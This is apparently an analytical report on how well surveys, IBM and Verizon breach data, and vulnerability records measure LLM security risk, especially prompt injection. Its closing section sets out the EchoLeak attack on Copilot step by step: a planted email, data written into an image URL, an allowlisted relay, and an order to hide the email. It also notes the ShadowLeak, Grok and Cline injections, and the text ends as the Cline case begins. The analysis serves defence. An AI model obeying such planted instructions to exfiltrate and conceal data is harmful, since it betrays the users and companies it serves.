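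In that edition, PwC asked security leaders which threats their organization was "least prepared to address" in the coming year. The 12 threats they could choose from didn't include attacks on AI systems, which ranked first a year later. Leaders may have become more worried in that time, but they could equally have ranked these attacks first in the earlier survey if PwC had listed them.

"Enabling and Protecting AI" ranked first in Evanta's *Top 3 Priorities for CISOs in 2026* (2026), a survey of 1,600 CISOs in communities that Gartner runs. It was a new option, and Evanta's discussion of it covers securing employees' use of AI, using AI for defense, and resisting attackers who use AI, so a CISO who wants a better chatbot for the security team and one who fears prompt injection would both have chosen it.

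PwC also changed how many threats leaders could rank. In the earlier edition, each percentage is the share of leaders who ranked a threat in their top three. *Botnets, adversarial attacks and data poisoning top leaders' AI threat list* (Markovic, 2026) reports a top five for the 2026 edition. The average percentage per threat can be at most 25 percent when leaders pick three of 12 options, but can reach 38 percent when they pick five of, say, 13. Ransomware rose from 20 percent to 33 percent between the editions, which is roughly the increase the extra picks would produce even if nobody had become less prepared for it.

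In a second PwC question, on "AI-enabled attacks," security and risk leaders felt least prepared for autonomous botnets (53 percent), adversarial attacks (52 percent) and data poisoning (52 percent). Autonomous botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers directed by AI, fit that label, but adversarial attacks and data poisoning are attacks on AI. Markovic explains that an adversarial attack subtly alters what an AI system sees so that it answers wrongly. A company with no AI models of its own has little exposure to data poisoning. The one-point difference is too small to matter, and because the question grouped both kinds of attack, the results don't show whether leaders feel less prepared for attackers' use of AI or for attacks on their own AI systems.

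Markovic's headline presents answers about readiness as a "threat list." The difference between being unready for an attack and considering it a top risk matters a lot for data poisoning. In PwC's survey, 52 percent of leaders ranked it among the AI attacks they were least ready for, but only 10 percent of the Alliance's respondents named it among their greatest AI risks. People arguing for or against a budget to prevent poisoning can therefore each cite a recent survey.

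Proofpoint's 78 percent is the share of CISOs who viewed generative AI as a security risk, a question they could answer without comparing it with other risks. When Proofpoint asked which technologies worried them, CISOs chose AI about as often as other technologies: 34 percent chose collaboration platforms, 33 percent chose AI assistants and agents, 33 percent chose business applications with outside integrations, and 31 percent chose public generative AI tools. Underhill (2026) adds in *AI and Human Risk Reshape CISO Priorities in 2026* that CISOs selected cloud account takeover more often than any other threat, at 33 percent.

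The finding that 77 percent of CISOs are concerned about losing customer data through public AI tools has the same weakness, because the question specifies both the harm and how it would happen. Few CISOs would want to say they were unconcerned. In the same survey, 86 percent said their controls effectively reduce the risks from AI and other modern ways of working, while 76 percent expected employees to use AI in ways that could expose sensitive data. Both can be true, but together they suggest that these CISOs tend to agree with the statements they are given. PwC's format has the opposite bias. When people must name the threats they are least prepared for, some threat will always look like a serious gap, even in companies that are well prepared for all of them.

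The change over time is more useful, because the bias toward agreement should affect both years about equally if Proofpoint kept its wording. The share of CISOs calling generative AI a security risk rose from 60 percent to 78 percent, while the share reporting a material loss of data fell from 66 percent to 53 percent. Proofpoint's *The risk has moved* (2026) lists misuse or misconfiguration of AI tools as a cause for 37 percent of those who did lose data. That is about a fifth of all the CISOs surveyed, which is a large share if they are right about the cause. The category also includes employees' mistakes and badly set permissions, so the figure is weak evidence about attackers.

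### Where the 32 percent came from

The widely repeated figure that 32 percent of organizations have suffered a prompt injection attack comes from Gartner's survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders in North America, Asia-Pacific, and Europe, the Middle East and Africa. The figure seems to contradict OWASP's finding that few injection incidents appear in the records.

Gartner's release of September 22, 2025 reports that 32 percent of organizations "experienced an attack on AI applications that leveraged the application prompt." Its example is attackers who write prompts to make a model produce biased or malicious output. Infosecurity Magazine's *Deepfake Attacks Hit Two-Thirds of Businesses* (2025) stayed close to this, reporting that the attacks "include" prompt injection. TechRadar's *Watch out* labeled the whole figure "Prompt-injection attacks against AI tools (32%)." ITPro's *Generative AI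 attacks are accelerating at an alarming rate* called it a "significant uptick," although Gartner's release contains no earlier figure for comparison.

A year later the number appeared again in a Darktrace post introducing findings from the company's own survey of more than 1,500 professionals. The post compares 62 percent of organizations that experienced a deepfake attack with 32 percent "that reported an AI prompt injection attack," and doesn't name Gartner. Both figures match Gartner's from the spring of 2025, when 32 percent of the sample was about 97 people, but a reader would naturally take them for new results from the larger sample.

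Gartner's release sets no threshold for success or harm, so the 97 people who answered yes could have counted very different events. A shopper who got a retailer's bot to insult the retailer would count, as would an attacker who used a hidden instruction to steal someone's email. An employee who talked an internal assistant out of its rules might also count, as might an attempt that a filter blocked. A company would have answered yes whether it had one attempt in the year or ten thousand.

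Thirty-two percent is rather low for attempted attacks, since any company with a public chatbot and a few thousand users has probably had somebody try to trick it within a year. Some of the organizations that said no may have had no AI application to attack, and others may not have looked. The Alliance's survey suggests that not knowing is common. In it, 20 percent of respondents reported an AI-related security incident, 21 percent weren't sure whether they'd had one, and nearly a third of the sample skipped the question. The Alliance suggests that rules on reporting incidents may have discouraged some of them from answering.

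The 32 percent is best read as the share of organizations whose security leader knew of at least one attempt, successful or not. On that reading, it is consistent with OWASP's records, since failed attempts on chatbots rarely end up in a public database. It is also weak evidence against the idea that injections are rare because attackers aren't interested. The evidence would be stronger if the answers distinguished attempts by criminals from those by bored customers.

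The 32 percent figure shouldn't be used as the likelihood in a risk register. For the mail assistant whose compromise would cost $2 million, it would give an exposure of $640,000 a year, enough to justify almost any control. But the likelihood has to be the chance of a successful theft from that assistant, and Gartner didn't ask whether attacks succeeded or involved theft.

### Who answers, and who pays

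Rankings vary by job title even within one survey. In PwC's 2026 results, exposure to quantum computing came seventh among the threats organizations felt least prepared for, but CISOs ranked it fourth. PwC thinks those closest to cyber risk see more urgency. The Alliance's sample is more mixed than a CISO-only survey's, with 12 percent in executive roles, 26 percent directors, 38 percent managers and 22 percent staff. Some of its respondents work for cloud providers or regulators. Proofpoint interviewed 100 CISOs in each country, so the United Arab Emirates had as many respondents as the United States.

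CISOs may also be the wrong people to ask about some of these risks. In Proofpoint's 2025 survey, only 14.5 percent of organizations gave primary responsibility for AI security to the CISO or security department, while 29 percent gave it to the chief information officer or IT. PwC found that 17 percent held the CISO or cyber function accountable for AI governance and risk. A CISO who doesn't run the company's AI applications will learn from data loss alerts that employees are pasting data into chatbots, but may never see how an engineering team has connected its agents.

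Specialists seem to rank prompt injection higher. OWASP's voters put it first, and Gartner analysts at a security summit in National Harbor named four threats where defenders are at a clear disadvantage: prompt injection, deepfakes, compromised AI applications and software supply-chain attacks. The analysts were judging how hard the attacks are to stop, not how much a company could lose from them. A bank manager could therefore rank leakage first and an engineer rank injection first without disagreeing about the facts.

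All five surveys come from organizations that sell something related to the answers. The Cloud Security Alliance says that Anjuna commissioned its report, and the listed contributors include an Anjuna collaborator. Anjuna's products rely on confidential computing, which protects data inside special hardware while software is using it. The sponsor's interest is easier to see in the report's advice than in its survey results, because the report recommends confidential computing several times but gives no result showing that respondents wanted it. The 61 percent figure could still be right, since most products that could prevent leakage aren't Anjuna's.

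Answer options can have a commercial slant too. When Darktrace asked what was holding back defenses against AI-powered threats, one of the most popular answers was "insufficient knowledge or use of AI-driven countermeasures," which Darktrace sells. Anyone who picks that answer accepts that such countermeasures are part of the solution. But sponsors also publish results that make their products look less urgent. Proofpoint reported that the share of CISOs who thought their organization was at risk of a material cyberattack in the next year had fallen from 76 to 61 percent.

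### What academic researchers found when they asked

University-style studies are smaller, but their designs avoid some of these problems. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (2026) had practitioners try three methods of threat modeling (working out in advance how someone could attack a system) on a specific application that used generative AI. The application took in outside material that might be untrustworthy and handled sensitive customer information.

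When asked an open question about which of the threats they had found were most valuable, the participants consistently named prompt injection, data poisoning and sensitive information disclosure. One called prompt injection "a real eye-opener" and said of leakage through cloud services that "we wouldn't have caught that on our own." These answers support the vendor surveys' emphasis on leakage. They also suggest that prompt injection may score low in those surveys partly because many respondents have never traced an attack through their own systems.

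The study doesn't show that injection deserves first place. The methods were designed to bring up threats like these, and the one participants rated highest was especially good at finding threats specific to generative AI. People also tend to value learning about a threat that is new to them. Another result points the other way, since all three methods got their lowest scores for identifying socio-technical threats, which arise from how people and technology interact. One example is an employee uploading a customer list to a personal chatbot account, which threat modeling on the approved application would not reveal.

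*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) takes more care to avoid prompting participants' answers. The researchers interviewed security operations staff, who watch for attacks and respond to alerts, about using LLMs in that work. Participants first discussed the challenges they had identified themselves. The interviewers then showed them five LLM-specific risks, which the researchers had chosen with help from two senior machine-learning experts. One was model drift, the gradual decline of a model's performance as conditions change, which can happen without an attacker.

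The order matters because the participants knew security but didn't necessarily know machine learning. A risk they raise unprompted is already on their minds, while one they rate as serious only after reading a definition may be new to them. A vendor's multiple-choice survey starts with the definitions, so its results can't separate the two. The interviews are also limited to AI used for security. An analyst may worry most about a model that misses an attack, even if the sales department's AI assistant is a bigger problem for the company.

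*Security Barriers to Trustworthy AI-Driven Cyber Threat Intelligence in Finance* (2026) also studies AI as a defensive tool, here for gathering and analyzing information about attackers. The researchers interviewed staff at financial institutions and consulting firms, then surveyed the same organizations to test their findings. The survey covered concern over adversarial AI, as well as trust in AI's recommendations, biased data, explainability and regulation. Because it went to the same organizations, it can show whether colleagues share the interviewees' views but not whether other banks do, so it is weaker confirmation than a survey of a fresh sample would have been.

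The questionnaire in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) asks separately about things that Gartner's 32 percent combines: how relevant participants think security is to machine learning, whether they have encountered a security issue in a project, and how severe it was for the project as a whole. A participant can therefore rate security as very relevant but report a single issue that hardly mattered. The attacks it describes include altered inputs that cause wrong predictions and malicious data added to a training set, which are more relevant to a model that scores loans than to an agent that reads email. But a company could easily adapt the questions and ask the engineers who run each AI application whether anyone has tried to inject instructions into it, whether any attempt worked, and what it cost.

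## Breach reports from IBM and Verizon

IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report* and Verizon's *Data Breach Investigations Report* are annual reports that start from breaches that have already happened, whereas opinion surveys ask security leaders what they expect or have noticed. IBM's report is the one that security teams "quietly use to justify next year's budget," according to SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026). The latest IBM edition, from July 2026, puts the average cost of a breach involving prompt injection at $5.89 million, compared with $4.99 million for breaches in general. The prompt injection figure probably comes from only about twenty companies.

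### How IBM and the Ponemon Institute price a breach

The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, recruits organizations that have had a data breach and interviews people who dealt with it. IBM sponsors the study, analyzes the results and publishes them. The 2026 edition covers breaches at 602 organizations between March 2025 and February 2026. Claims Journal's *Cost of a Data Breach Reaches Record $5 Million on Average* (2026) reports more than 3,550 interviewees, about six per organization.

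IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* defines a breach as an event that potentially puts confidential records at risk, such as personal data, medical details or trade secrets. Many LLM failures don't meet this definition. A contract clause that a model made up puts no records at risk, and neither does a runaway cloud bill, so the report can't be used to compare misinformation or unbounded consumption with the other risks.

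Ponemon also leaves out very small and very large breaches. In 2026 it included only breaches of 2,590 to 115,380 records, according to Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026). If a hidden instruction made an assistant forward a single merger plan, the breach would be too small for the study, even though the loss could be enormous.

The researchers add up the costs of four activities:

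- Detection and escalation, which includes investigators, audits and crisis management.
- Notification, which includes letters to customers and dealings with regulators.
- Post-breach response, which includes credit monitoring, legal fees and fines.
- Lost business, which includes downtime and customers who leave.

In the 2025 edition of IBM's report, the average breach cost $4.44 million: $1.47 million for detection and escalation, $0.39 million for notification, $1.20 million for post-breach response and $1.38 million for lost business. Interviewees mark a position on a number line for each category rather than give an exact amount, which protects confidentiality and persuades more companies to answer. The lost business figure is especially uncertain because Ponemon extrapolates part of it from how many customers left. In 2026, detection and lost business together made up 63 percent of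 the total.

IBM acknowledges that it did not draw its sample scientifically and that margins of error therefore "can't be applied to this data." Nobody tested whether the companies that declined to take part had cheaper or costlier breaches, and IBM believes the sample leans toward companies with mature privacy or security programs. Each edition uses a new set of companies, which the researchers match to earlier ones by features such as industry and headcount. IBM also sells security software and services, so it has a commercial interest in reporting that AI and automation in security operations save $1.93 million per breach. Companies that use these tools extensively are probably better defended in other ways too.

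### Attacks on AI in IBM's sample

The share of organizations reporting a breach of an AI model or application rose from 13 percent in 2025 to 21 percent in 2026, according to the law firm Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026). That is a rise from about 78 organizations to about 126. Chance alone would very rarely produce such a gap between two random samples of this size.

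Some of the rise may still come from companies getting better at detecting breaches rather than from more attacks. IBM (2025), the first of IBM's reports to ask about AI security, found that another 8 percent of organizations did not know whether attackers had compromised their AI. If all of them had suffered a breach, the 2025 figure would also have been 21 percent.

Of the organizations with an AI breach in 2026, 92 percent lacked proper access controls for their AI, down slightly from 97 percent. This is IBM's most quoted AI finding, but on its own it says little about whether such controls work, because most companies might lack them. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) supplies the missing comparison: 40 percent of organizations used access controls on AI models and data. Applied to the whole sample, these percentages give:

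| | Organizations | With an AI breach | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access controls on AI | 241 | 10 | 4% |
| No such controls | 361 | 116 | 32% |

Part of this eightfold difference is surely an artifact. People who have just been through a breach are likely to say their controls were not "proper," and the two percentages may come from differently worded questions. Companies that control access to their AI probably also patch faster and watch their networks more closely. Even so, a difference this large is decent support for limiting access, which OWASP and the NCSC's David C recommend on other grounds.

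IBM also asked what kind of incident occurred. Model inversion means reconstructing sensitive training data from a model's answers. Model evasion means altering an input so that the model produces a wrong output. An API (application programming interface) lets one program use another. IBM's release and article on the 2026 edition give shares for only the two most common causes and average costs for only the two most expensive attacks.

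| Type or cause of AI incident | Share of AI incidents, 2025 | Share, 2026 | Average cost, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compromised APIs, applications or plug-ins | 30% | 27% | – |
| Cloud misconfiguration affecting AI | Not listed | 27% | – |
| Model inversion | 24% | – | $6.07 million |
| Model evasion | 21% | – | – |
| Prompt injection | 17% | – | $5.89 million |
| Data poisoning | 15% | – | – |

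In 2025, prompt injection ranked fourth of the five types. It affected 17 percent of the organizations with an AI incident, or about 2 percent of all organizations in the study. This fits the low count in the records OWASP collected.

Connected software ranked first in the breach evidence, but few respondents in the Cloud Security Alliance's survey named supply-chain risk among their top AI risks. This is the clearest difference between opinion and evidence. Many more respondents named excessive permissions, which agrees more closely with IBM's findings on access controls.

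SecureWorld concludes that the main danger is the API and cloud problems that companies have had for years, rather than "someone jailbroke our chatbot." That is reasonable advice about where to look first, but IBM's categories don't cleanly separate the two. The 2025 shares add up to 107 percent because a company could give several answers. An attacker who takes over a plug-in and uses it to feed hidden instructions to an assistant has committed both a supply-chain compromise and a prompt injection. The interviewees, who included finance chiefs and business unit managers, also chose the labels themselves. Inversion surprisingly outranks prompt injection, even though it is a fairly specialized attack. Some interviewees may have used the word for any case in which a model leaked data.

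IBM's 2025 summary states that 60 percent of AI incidents led to compromised data, which is probably too high. That figure equals the sum of two detailed results, 31 percent for unauthorized access to sensitive data and 29 percent for loss of data integrity. Since a company could report both, the true share may be anywhere from 31 to 60 percent.

### The $5.89 million average

IBM's researchers say inversion and prompt injection are costly because they change how a model reasons and responds, "expanding remediation beyond technical recovery into trust and governance" (quoted in Cybersecurity Dive, 2026). Besides making any technical fix, a bank whose assistant obeyed a stranger's email would have to work out what else the assistant did and convince customers that it is safe to use. That would add to investigation costs and lost business, the two largest components of the total.

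The explanation is plausible, but the sample is tiny. If prompt injection made up the same share of AI incidents in 2026 as in 2025, the number of organizations behind the average is:

602 × 0.21 × 0.17 ≈ 21

The true number could be somewhat higher. But if IBM again listed attack types and causes together, prompt injection accounted for at most 27 percent (34 organizations), the share of the most common causes.

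Breach costs vary so much that an average over 21 companies is very imprecise. IBM's national averages for 2025 ran from $1.22 million in Brazil to $10.22 million in the United States. Weighted by the number of companies from each country, they have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of about $2.5 million. Suppose, generously, that costs never varied within a country. The 95 percent margin of error for a random sample of 21 would still be:

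1.96 × $2.5 million / √21 ≈ $1.1 million

That gives a range of about $4.8 million to $7.0 million, which includes the overall average of $4.99 million. The real uncertainty is larger because costs vary within countries and the sample isn't random.

A slightly different mix of countries could also produce the whole gap. American breaches averaged $11.5 million in 2026, and American companies made up 11 percent of the sample in 2025. If that share held in 2026, breaches elsewhere averaged about $4.2 million. A typical group of 21 companies would include two or three American ones. A group with five would average $5.9 million, even if prompt injection added nothing to the cost of a breach.

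IBM singled out prompt injection and inversion because they were the most expensive types, which creates a further bias. When several small groups have similar true costs, the highest averages are usually partly due to chance. The previous edition does not show a large premium either. In 2025, breaches involving an attack on an AI model cost an average of $4.46 million, only $20,000 more than breaches in general.

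IBM's figure is a fair reason to believe that a prompt injection breach can cost as much as other serious breaches, but it is poor evidence that such a breach costs $900,000 more. The $180,000 gap between inversion and prompt injection isn't meaningful.

### Shadow AI, and attackers who use AI

IBM's results on shadow AI cover far more companies. The share of organizations reporting an incident that involved it rose from 20 percent to 43 percent, or about 259 organizations, and the average cost of these breaches rose from $4.63 million to $5.39 million. The average for all breaches was $4.99 million, so those without shadow AI must have averaged about $4.69 million, or $700,000 less. Shadow AI may not cause all of this difference, because large companies have both more employees who work around the rules and more to lose.

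A similar number from 2025, $670,000, is instead the difference in breach costs between companies with a lot of shadow AI and those with little or none, whether or not shadow AI played any part in the breach. Breaches that did involve shadow AI cost about $200,000 more than average that year, and 65 percent of them exposed customers' personal data, compared with 53 percent of breaches overall.

*IBM finds 92% of companies hit by AI security breaches lacked basic* (Joos, 2026) reports that incidents involving AI cost an average of $5.33 million and those without it $4.70 million. These figures fit the overall average of $4.99 million only if about 46 percent of breaches involved AI. That group must be much wider than the 21 percent with a breached model or application, and it probably includes shadow AI, so the $5.33 million is not the average cost of an attack on AI.

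IBM (2026) reports that one in four malicious breaches were AI-enabled, a 56 percent increase over the previous year, and that these cost an average of $6 million. The increase, from 16 to 25 percent, may not be real, because IBM's 2025 report gives the 16 percent as a share of all breaches, not just malicious ones. *IBM 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (Underhill, 2026) puts malicious attacks at 55 percent of breaches in 2026, so AI-enabled attacks would make up about 14 percent of all breaches, slightly less than the year before. The increase is real only if the 2025 figure also excluded breaches caused by human error and IT failures.

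Joos reports that malicious breaches in the 2026 comparison averaged $6.04 million with AI and $5.03 million without it. Both figures are above the average for all breaches, which confirms that the comparison covers only part of the sample. Security Management's headline nevertheless gives $6 million as the average cost of any data breach, overstating the overall average by a fifth.

Baker Donelson lists deepfake impersonation as the most common AI-enabled attack, at 45 percent, with AI-enabled malware and AI-generated phishing at 19 percent each. None of these attacks justifies spending more to protect an LLM.

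### Why IBM's percentages are not yearly probabilities

Every organization in IBM's study had a breach, because that is how Ponemon chose them. The 21 percent is therefore the chance that a breached organization had a breach involving its AI. A risk register needs the chance that a company will have one in the coming year, which also depends on how often companies have breaches at all:

yearly chance of an AI breach = yearly chance of any breach × 0.21

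IBM's study can't show the first factor, which is the percentage of companies like the CISO's that have a breach of this size each year. If it is 5 percent, the resulting yearly chance is about 1 percent, and if it is 30 percent, the chance is about 6 percent. For prompt injection, with the 2025 share of 17 percent, the same assumptions give yearly chances of about 0.2 percent and 1.1 percent.

Even these estimates assume that the organizations Ponemon recruited are typical of breached companies. The estimates would also be averages across companies with very different systems.

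### What Verizon counts

Verizon pools records that partners contribute from their own work instead of interviewing victims. The Center for Internet Security has contributed for 13 years, according to its *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026). Verdict puts the 2026 edition at 31,000 incidents in 145 countries, including 22,000 confirmed breaches. The collection is far larger than IBM's, but it isn't a random sample either, because it depends on who contributes and which incidents they see.

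Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) reports that attackers got in by exploiting software flaws in 31 percent of breaches. For the first time in the report's 19 years, flaws overtook stolen credentials as the most common way in. Verizon says that attackers now use AI to exploit known flaws within hours instead of months. AI has apparently helped attackers more with speed than with originality. According to Positive Technologies' *Verizon DBIR 2026*, most of the AI-generated malware samples reproduced what existing malware did, and fewer than 2.5 percent used new or rare techniques. For most companies, the sensible response is to patch faster, with funding from the general security budget.

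Verizon's data is from 2025, so it predates the most capable models of 2026. Attackers' techniques may have changed since then.

Verizon's findings on employees' use of AI come from the records of data loss prevention (DLP) software, which monitors what leaves a company's devices and flags or blocks anything that breaks its rules, such as an engineer pasting source code into a personal chatbot account. In these records, shadow AI is now the third most common non-malicious action by insiders, and its share has quadrupled in a year. Security Point Break (2026) reports that employees submitted source code more than any other data type, followed by images and structured data. Research and technical documents appeared in 3.2 percent of violations involving unauthorized AI.

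These are policy violations, and most of them may have done no harm. If the chatbot's provider deletes the engineer's code the next day, the company has lost nothing, but the violation still counts. The fourfold rise may also be partly due to companies adding rules for AI sites that their software didn't previously cover. Source code may lead the list partly because software can recognize it more easily than a paragraph of strategy. Still, DLP software records what employees do directly, so it avoids the surveys' bias toward agreement.

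Verizon also found that the share of employees who regularly use AI on corporate devices rose from 15 percent to 45 percent in a year. The report, which Data Privacy and Security Insider quotes, counts regular users of AI "authorized or not," so the 45 percent includes employees who use company-licensed assistants. Verizon's press release nonetheless describes the increase as a tripling of "unapproved" shadow AI, and Verdict repeats that description.

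A better indicator of shadow AI is that 67 percent of employees who used AI services on corporate devices did so through non-corporate accounts. If that rate also holds for regular users, about 30 percent of all employees (0.67 × 0.45) regularly use AI through an account the company doesn't control. Some of them may have permission, but the company still can't set how long the provider keeps the data or check afterward what they typed.

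### Whether Verizon's scheme can record a prompt injection

Verizon's analysts describe incidents in a standard form called VERIS, the Vocabulary for Event Recording and Incident Sharing. Each entry covers who acted, what they did, which asset they affected and what happened to it. Prompt injection fits this structure. An analyst could record OWASP's support ticket attack, in which an assistant dumps a database, as an external actor, a hacking action, a database and a loss of confidentiality.

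Such cases are hard to count because a SQL injection that emptied the same database would get the same four entries. To tell the two apart, analysts need a more specific label under "hacking" and must use it consistently. The investigator must also recognize the attack, or the case could easily be recorded as employee error or misuse.

Verizon's summary of its 2026 findings gives no figure for prompt injection. The omission is weak evidence that such attacks are rare, because a few dozen cases would hardly stand out among 22,000 breaches even if analysts had labeled every one correctly.

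### The two reports side by side

| | IBM and Ponemon, 2026 | Verizon, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Interviews at 602 breached organizations | 31,000 incidents, including 22,000 confirmed breaches |
| Period | March 2025 to February 2026 | 2025 |
| Most common way in | Phishing | Software flaws, 31% |
| Shadow AI | Incidents at 43% of organizations | Third most common non-malicious insider action in DLP records |
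| Access to AI | 92% of organizations with an AI breach lacked proper controls | 67% of users went through non-corporate accounts |
| Prompt injection | $5.89 million average | No price |

The reports disagree about how attackers most often get in, which is unsurprising because they find their cases differently. Their figures on suppliers also measure different things. IBM's 2025 report traced 15 percent of breaches to a vendor or supply-chain compromise, counting only the attacker's first way in, while Verizon counted any breach that involved a third party and found 48 percent. A company choosing an AI supplier should pay more attention to Verizon's broader figure, because a supplier can make a breach worse even if the breach started elsewhere.

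Both reports identify access and data handling as companies' main problems with AI. IBM found AI systems that too many people or programs could reach through poorly secured connections and cloud settings. Verizon found employees moving company data into accounts that the company can't see. The agreement is somewhat more convincing because IBM's evidence comes from interviews about breaches, while Verizon's comes partly from software that logs what employees do. It also matches the surveys, in which security leaders ranked data leakage first.

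IBM's rise in AI breaches may reflect wider use of AI rather than greater risk per application. The share of breached organizations with an AI breach rose by about 60 percent in IBM's data, while regular use of AI tripled in Verizon's. If companies deployed their own AI applications about as quickly as employees took up chatbots, the risk per application may even have fallen. This is a guess, because neither report counts applications.

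Multiplying IBM's cost of a breach by a percentage from Verizon doesn't give a company's expected yearly loss. Verizon's percentages, like IBM's, are shares of recorded breaches, so they leave out companies that had none. For prompt injection, Verizon's summary gives no frequency at all.

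## Disclosed exploits and real harm: EchoLeak and what followed

IBM and Verizon don't measure how often prompt injection causes losses, so people who argue about its likelihood usually point to individual cases. The best known is EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an outsider extract a company's data by sending an email. Microsoft fixed it and knows of no attacker who used it. In February 2026, an attacker got unwanted software onto developers' machines through the coding tool Cline, probably with the help of a prompt injection. Anthropic's models have also broken into real organizations' systems during tests, without prompt injection.

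### How an email could make Copilot leak data

Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's own material. It searches the employee's mailbox, stored files, internal sites and Teams chats, as Ravia (2025) explains in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*. Ravia leads the research team that found the flaw, which then belonged to the company Aim Security. Outsiders can't question Copilot, but anyone can email an employee, and Copilot reads the mailbox. The attack had four steps:

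1. The attacker sends an email that looks like routine office guidance. Its instructions seem to address the employee, so Microsoft's injection filter lets it through.
2. The employee later asks Copilot about a topic that the email mentions, and Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents. The researchers made this more likely by covering many everyday topics in one long message.
3. Copilot follows the instructions. It picks out the most sensitive information it has retrieved and writes it into the web address of an image in its answer. Copilot normally removes outside links, but it missed some ways of writing them.
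4. The employee's browser loads the image automatically. It would have blocked an unknown address, but a Teams service on Microsoft's approved list passed the request on to the attacker's server.

The email also contained an instruction for Copilot not to mention it. According to Reddy and Gujral (2025) in *EchoLeak*, the victim would have seen at most what looked like a broken link or image. Security researchers call this a "zero-click" attack because the employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything. The employee did have to use Copilot, though, and the attacker could get only what was in Copilot's context at that moment, such as the chat history and the documents it had fetched for that question.

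Aim reported the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and both companies published details on June 11. Ravia says no setting or user behavior could have prevented the attack, and recommends guardrails that Aim developed. According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft's changes reportedly included options to keep outside messages away from Copilot in some situations. That would block the first step of the attack, but salespeople may not find Copilot worth having if it ignores clients' emails.

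### Why the flaw scored both 9.3 and 7.5

EchoLeak's CVE number, the standard public identifier for a software flaw, is CVE-2025-32711. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10 (critical), and the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) rated it 7.5 (high), according to the copy of the CVE record at GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database.

Microsoft and NVD agree that the attack is easy, since it works remotely and needs no login or user action. They disagree about its effects: Microsoft judged that it crosses a security boundary and slightly damages data integrity, while NVD accepted neither point. In the standard formula, crossing the boundary alone raises the score from 7.5 to 8.6, and the integrity damage accounts for the rest of the difference between the two scores. Microsoft's view of the boundary seems more sensible, because the attacker starts with only the ability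 to send an email and ends up with internal files.

Neither score depends on how many attackers are trying or how many companies have lost data, so a 9.3 doesn't help fill in the likelihood column of a risk register. The record also includes a score from the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates the chance that someone will try to exploit a flaw within 30 days. This score is a probability, but it overstates the risk from EchoLeak because it counts attempts that would fail. On November 16, 2026, a year and a half after Microsoft fixed the flaw, EPSS still gave it 7.2 percent, higher than about 94 percent of vulnerabilities. Compounded over twelve months, that is about 59 percent.

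SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot 'zero-click' vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that, according to Microsoft's disclosure, nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild. Ravia goes further, writing that Microsoft "has confirmed that no customers were affected." Microsoft runs the servers, so it was best placed to check, but it also had the most to lose from finding a victim. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection "weaponized to cause concrete data exfiltration in a production AI system," though the only known thefts were demonstrations by the researchers who discovered the flaw.

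### The same event in three records

| Record | What it would contain for EchoLeak | How the event is classified |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability database | One entry covering every Copilot customer, with exploitation marked "none" | "Information Disclosure" in the title, injection in the description and weakness code |
| Breach report | Nothing, because no company is known to have lost data | – |
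| Customer's risk register | A row such as "an outsider's email makes Copilot disclose confidential data" | Disclosure, injection or supplier risk, depending on who writes the row |

Microsoft titled the entry "M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability." The title describes the consequence, which customers most need to know, while the weakness code describes the cause. GCVE (2025) lists another Copilot flaw, from October 2025, with the same title and a code for command injection. Someone who classified the two flaws by title would count both as disclosures and miss any injection.

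Even with more detailed labels, analysts classify EchoLeak differently. Reddy and Gujral match its steps to five entries in the 2023 OWASP list, including injection, excessive agency and disclosure. Ravia matches it to three and considers indirect prompt injection the best fit. This supports the idea that OWASP's records contain few injections partly because people file them by their consequences, but two Copilot flaws are too few to show how much of the gap this explains.

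A vulnerability database can also undercount harm. If criminals had used EchoLeak against 500 companies, the database would still have one entry, while a breach report could list 500 breaches.

The hardest column in the risk register is again likelihood. Reddy and Gujral say that more than 10,000 businesses had adopted Copilot by mid-2024, and none is known to have lost data through EchoLeak. A common rule of thumb for zero events in *n* independent trials puts the upper limit of the 95 percent range at 3/*n*:

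3 / 10,000 = 0.03 percent

The exposure from a $2 million theft comes to at most $600, low enough for the company to stop worrying about it, but that figure depends on wrongly counting the 10,000 businesses as independent trials. The sample is closer to one flaw, which researchers happened to report first. The businesses all used the same service, and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency marked the attack as automatable, so a criminal group that found the flaw before Aim did could have attacked thousands of them in a week.

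EchoLeak therefore tells a security team a lot about severity and about which defenses can fail together, but very little about how often such thefts happen. Later disclosures do show that the weakness keeps coming back:

- ShadowLeak used a hidden instruction in an email to make ChatGPT's Deep Research agent send out data from a Gmail inbox. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the request came from the agent's servers, so the victim's company might see no trace of it in its own logs. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025, and there was no public evidence of victims.
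- In July 2026, four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days, according to Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*.
- In August 2026, a researcher at the security company Adversa got xAI's Grok to leak users' chats by hiding encrypted instructions on a web page. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) adds that Grok was still leaking two months after the warning, and that another attack had made Copilot give away a password that same week.

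A company that listed EchoLeak by name in its risk register could have closed that entry in June 2025, but it should have kept an entry for the general scenario open.

### Cline: a flaw that somebody used

Cline makes an AI coding agent. In December 2025 it began using Claude, Anthropic's model, to automatically sort the bug reports on its public GitHub page. Anyone with a GitHub account could file a report, and Claude could run commands on the machine that processed the reports. Cline's *Postmortem* (2026) acknowledges that a report's title could therefore contain instructions that tricked Claude into running an attacker's code.

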